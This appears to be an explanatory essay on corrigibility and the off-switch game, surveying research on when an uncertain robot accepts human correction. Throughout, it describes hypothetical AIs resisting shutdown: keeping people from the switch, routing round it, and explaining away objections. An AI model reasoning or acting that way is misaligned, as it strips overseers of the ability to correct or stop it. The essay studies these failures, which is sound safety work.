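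A robot that is certain of the goal is indifferent to letting a human check its action, provided the check carries no penalty. This indifference is a weak protection, because the robot will act at once if there is any penalty for delay or any chance that the human will wrongly stop a good action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is optimal for such a robot only if the human is fully rational. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch.

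In the paper's model of an imperfect human, she allows the action with probability π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−βU)), where β measures her reliability as before. (The paper's own β is the inverse of this one.) With β = 0.3, she wrongly stops an action worth 10 about 5 per cent of the time, so a robot certain of that value loses 0.47 on average by waiting for her decision. The uncertain robot from the first example loses nearly as much from her mistakes, but it still expects 8.6 from waiting, compared with 0 from switching off.

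If the robot's belief is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting splits into two parts:

σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(she overrides the robot's best guess)

The first part is what the robot gains because she is more likely to stop worse actions. The second is what it would lose if she pressed the switch at random. When σ² is zero, only the loss is left, and the robot sees her pressing the switch as no different from a random shutdown. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

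Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human cannot simply write down her utility function correctly, so their robot starts the game uncertain about it. In the keyboard case she can, so the robot no longer has that uncertainty as a reason to wait.

Designers cannot rely on simply making the robot less sure of the goal than its evidence warrants. In the paper's simulations, the extra uncertainty strengthens the robot's incentive to wait for correction but lowers the value it produces, and the loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from.

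### Asking and obeying

A robot with a sensible model of typed messages would never become certain, since some messages are wrong. Suppose the human types that the same action, worth 10 or −100, is good. If the robot assumes that 1 per cent of messages are wrong, its probability that the action is bad falls from 0.1 to 0.0011. Asking her to confirm would raise the expected reward by 0.11. If asking reduces the reward by 0.5, the robot acts without asking, which is the right choice by its own estimate. If it assumed that 5 per cent of messages were wrong, asking would raise the expected reward by 0.58, so it would ask.

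But a robot that doesn't ask may still stop when told. Suppose she is watching and presses the switch unprompted, and the robot expects her to make the wrong choice about the switch 1 per cent of the time. The press then exactly cancels the effect of the message, so the robot's probability that the action is bad returns to 0.1. Acting is again worth −1, and the robot stops.

A robot that was certain of the goal would treat the press as a mistake and carry on, even after ten more presses. A robot that was slightly less certain could also ignore a single press. If presses are wrong 1 per cent of the time and the robot assumes that only one message in a thousand is wrong, one press raises its probability that the action is bad to just 0.011, and it still expects 8.8 from going ahead. It would stop after one press only if it took the error rate for messages to be above about 0.9 per cent.

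An exception is a robot that is certain of the goal and also certain that the human never slips. Its model gives a press probability zero, so if she presses anyway, Bayes' rule divides zero by zero and doesn't determine what the robot should believe. A designer can then have the robot conclude that she was right. If the model allows even a tiny chance that she slips, the designer no longer has that choice, because the robot can treat the press as a slip and keep its belief about the goal.

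All of this depends on the robot's estimates of error. Suppose the robot assumes that 1 per cent of messages are wrong when the true figure is 20 per cent. If asking reduces the reward by 0.5, the robot still doesn't ask, and it loses an average of 2.2 each time the human types that the action is good.

How much the robot still has to ask also depends on what the human sends. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) have her send comparisons before the robot moves. In their example she compares risottos with different amounts of butter, saying for instance that 6.5 is better than 3.5. The robot estimates her taste from these comparisons, then makes a new recipe, does nothing or lets her decide. They confirm that, when she sometimes chooses wrongly, the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utility. A handful of comparisons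 preserves that uncertainty, but a complete list would remove it, since the robot only needs to know the order of two recipes to choose between them.

### Fully updated deference

The off-switch game has one round, and the switch is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot could learn about the human's goal in some other way, it might do best to disable the switch, learn, and then decide for itself.

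*Problem of fully updated deference*, a page from the online encyclopedia Arbital, turns this point into a general objection. Researchers call a machine corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. One proposal for making an advanced AI corrigible is to leave it uncertain about its goal and have it treat people as better informed. If they reach for the switch, it should infer that it has the goal wrong. The objection is that, instead of being switched off, the AI would do better to study people until it knows what they know and then pursue the goal itself.

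Suppose an AI considers three goals equally likely, and pursuing the right one is worth 10 and a wrong one 0. If it lets people switch it off, they will pursue the right goal less skilfully and achieve 6. Guessing now is worth 3.3 on average, so if those are its only options, it accepts shutdown. But if it can first learn the goal by watching people, and doing so reduces the value by 1, it expects 9. It then has reason to keep them away from the switch even before it has learned anything. If people can type in the goal without effort, learning it reduces the value by almost nothing, and the AI expects nearly 10.

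The page rejects two ways of keeping the AI open to correction. Designers could have the AI assume that human behaviour reveals nothing about the right goal, but it would then have no reason to think people would pursue that goal better than it could. Or they could give it uncertainty that no evidence can resolve. Once it had learned all it could, it would maximise the average of the remaining goals, and that average is as fixed as any goal typed in at the start. If it couldn't tell whether paperclips or staples were valuable, it might fill half the universe with each, which would score better on that average than anything people were likely to do.

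The difficulty also extends to the rule the AI learns by. If people see that the rule is leading the AI to the wrong goal and try to replace it, the AI judges the new rule by that wrong goal and resists. In the keyboard case, the robot's code is part of the rule, so the robot may also resist a human who types "you are reading my numbers backwards".

In an interview with Hadfield-Menell, Filan raised a version of the objection that a robot will at some point have learned all it can from what people do. Hadfield-Menell answered that people's preferences may drift, in which case there is always more to learn. The basic CIRL game excludes this possibility by keeping θ fixed. He also said that nobody needs an off switch if the designers set up the inference correctly and the uncertainty has truly gone. Finally, he thought it was probably a mistake to build systems whose behaviour tends towards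 a fully rational policy in the first place.

His second answer is right, and the Arbital page makes the same point. If people could specify a learning rule that reliably led to the right goal, they could switch the AI on and trust it. The dispute is about whether anyone can specify such a rule. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a plain-language account of the exchange, describes an imaginary AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour but isn't quite sure what that colour is. This AI would readily accept correction about the colour.

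### A sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives worked examples in which the robot is wrong about something it isn't uncertain about. In one, a robot chooses between a safe route, worth 1 to the human, and a risky one, worth 2 − 52θ. θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky route is worth either 2 or −50. One robot in ten has a programming error that turns the minus sign into a plus. A robot with this error calculates that the risky route is worth 2 or 54, so it takes that route whatever the human tells it and whatever it believes about θ.

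Typing θ doesn't help her, because the faulty robot can read θ perfectly and still get the reward wrong. Even if every robot knew θ from the start, the nine in ten that are good would average 1.5 and the faulty one would average −24, so the overall average would be −1.05.

Carey then puts an off switch partway along the risky route. A faulty robot that decides for itself whether to obey ignores the switch. If the programmers have hard-coded the robots to shut down on command, the human can order every robot to take the safe route and shut down any that reaches the switch, which gives her an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot will go round the switch if it can find a way.

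Rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown doesn't reliably fix this. If the reward is large, the good robots shut down too, and she gets nothing. If it equals what the robot would have earned by continuing, small differences determine what the robot does. A robot that loses slightly by going around the switch will walk up to the switch and let her shut it down, while one that gains slightly, perhaps by reusing the switch's parts, will avoid being shut down.

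These results don't contradict the theorem about the off-switch game, which assumes that the robot's belief is correct given its evidence. Carey objects that people want an off switch for when such assumptions fail. He would rather have shutdown depend on one small module that engineers can verify than on the robot's entire prior and reward function being right.

A robot that knew about this kind of fault would behave much better. If the faulty robot knew that θ was 1 and allowed for a one-in-ten chance that its sign was wrong, it would gain 5 by waiting at the switch for the human's decision, and it would shut down if she told it to. Carey would reply that a sign error is only one example. A wrong prior or discount rate can do similar damage, and no robot can do Bayesian reasoning over every mistake its designers might have made.

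Hadfield-Menell described a related result to Filan. In each round of a repeated game, a person tells the robot which of ten actions to take, and the robot may do something else. A robot that weighs her order against its own estimate of her preferences does better than one that always obeys, if its model includes the features she cares about. Irrelevant extra features do little harm, because the robot eventually rules them out. If important features are missing, it can disobey her in the first round and end up "confidently wrong". He concluded that designers should let a robot weigh orders against its own estimate only where they have good reason to think they have identified what matters, as they might for a self-driving car. Elsewhere he would have it defer, at least for a long initial period.

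### Many rounds, mistakes and the price of asking

Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, kept the robot's model correct and relaxed other assumptions of the off-switch game.

Freedman and Gleave first let the game run for 100 rounds. The robot proposes one of two actions, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot correctly infers that the action is bad, but it has 99 rounds left and another action to propose. It therefore stays on, does nothing for the rest of the round and then proposes the other action. Freedman and Gleave fix this by letting the human say "wait" as well as "shut down". If she still says "shut down", the robot learns that nothing it could propose is worth staying on for. A human with a keyboard could easily type either message. Here a richer channel makes the robot easier to correct, a benefit missing from the argument for worry.

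In the next version of the model, the human can make mistakes. Long plans are hard to judge, so a robot that asks her to approve a plan for many rounds has more reason to discount her answer. It could ask only about small, simple steps, but then it has to ask constantly, and an assistant that checks before picking up every mug and rinsing every plate would be safe but practically useless. If each question carries a penalty, the best policy is to skip some of them.

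Freedman and Gleave found the failures fairly mild. Their disobedient robots mostly paused or did something cautious, and were unlikely to carry out the plan the human had just rejected. This is reassuring only about robots whose models are right, because the examples cover no others.

A commenter on the post argued that the trouble starts when the robot's model of the person, or its prior over her values, is wrong. If the robot knows exactly how she is irrational, it can cope with her irrationality. The commenter also doubted that small steps are safe to approve, because nobody could judge a plan by inspecting the individual bits a computer was about to send over the internet. Gleave largely agreed about the models. If an AI is convinced that a person loves vanilla ice cream, he wrote, her asking for chocolate won't change its mind, because it may decide that she has a bias against admitting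 her plain tastes.

The ice cream example shows the most worrying form of the step about later actions. The human is still typing in plain English and the robot understands every word, but its model already has an explanation for anything she might say.

### Who reports to whom

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in a footnote to the off-switch paper that the switch is worth keeping even if the robot knows the human's utility function exactly, because the human may know facts about the world that the robot doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) work out what happens when each player knows something the other doesn't.

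In their example, a human asks an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version its code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely:

| Her system | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, which is worth 1 on average. They do better if the assistant asks about the newer code but runs the older code without asking, since the worst outcome of running the older code is only −1. This is worth 1.75. So in the best policy pair, the assistant sometimes bypasses the user, even though it has the right goal and she is perfectly rational.

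Now suppose she has a keyboard and types the version number. The assistant runs the code only if it is compatible, and the average rises to 2. The assistant never needs to ask her anything. Alternatively, the assistant could report which version its code is for and let her decide whether to run it. The average is again 2, but the assistant defers to her every time. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if either player can communicate everything it has observed, the other can make all the decisions with no loss.

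The keyboard doesn't by itself require the human to hand over control. In a CIRL game the robot has no private information, and she could approve each of its steps without loss if approving took no effort and she never made mistakes. She hands over control because deciding takes effort or because the robot judges better than she does. When the channel is only partial, Garber and colleagues show that letting the assistant say more, or letting the human say less, can each make the assistant defer less often in the best policy pair.

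### Correction that doesn't rely on doubt

Two proposals from 2025 are meant to make a robot accept correction however sure it is of its goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* starts from any goal and gives every action two versions, one that accepts updates to the goal and one that rejects them. The reward for both versions is the long-run value the action would have if the robot rejected updates, plus a small bonus δ for accepting them. If that value is 10, the robot gets 10 for rejecting updates and 10 + δ for accepting them. The robot gets this reward when it chooses the action and gives no weight to later rewards, so it has no reason to protect them from an update.

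*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a small set of separate reward functions instead of one, and proves that they guarantee corrigibility in an adapted version of the game that Garber and colleagues study. The paper defines the switch as working if the robot would end up off after waiting and receiving the order to turn off.

Both proposals move away from the CIRL idea that a robot should accept correction because it is informative. They give up the judgement in the toddler example. A robot that accepts every update will also accept a mistaken one. Both proposals also need a correct implementation, though a single bonus is easier to check than a complete model of human error.

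A third reply stays within CIRL. In July 2026, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac described their pragmatic robot as corrigible because the human can convey and achieve any goal, whatever the robot believed at first, whereas a literal robot sometimes can't be corrected in one step. This protects her from a bad prior but not from a misread first action, because that action leaves the robot fully confident about her goal, and its belief is already settled before she acts again.

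### Which premises survive

The first three steps hold in the CIRL game, but the fourth is false. The human has nothing to add after her message, so a robot that ignores her from then on does no harm.

Outside the game, the fourth step is true, and the second and third become matters of degree. A robot that expects some messages to be wrong keeps a little doubt about the goal. That doubt may be too small to justify asking a question but enough to make the robot stop when the human objects. The third step is therefore too strong, because a robot that doesn't ask questions may still accept correction.

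The conclusion still holds for two kinds of error. The first is an error to which the robot gives no probability, or far too little, such as Carey's reversed sign or a missing feature. The human's objections can't correct it, because the robot explains them away. The second is an error the robot would have corrected if she had objected, but she had already left. The first kind can happen without a keyboard, since a robot can also become confidently wrong by watching demonstrations, but the keyboard lets this happen in one step, before she has seen the robot do anything. She can avoid the second kind by staying to watch.
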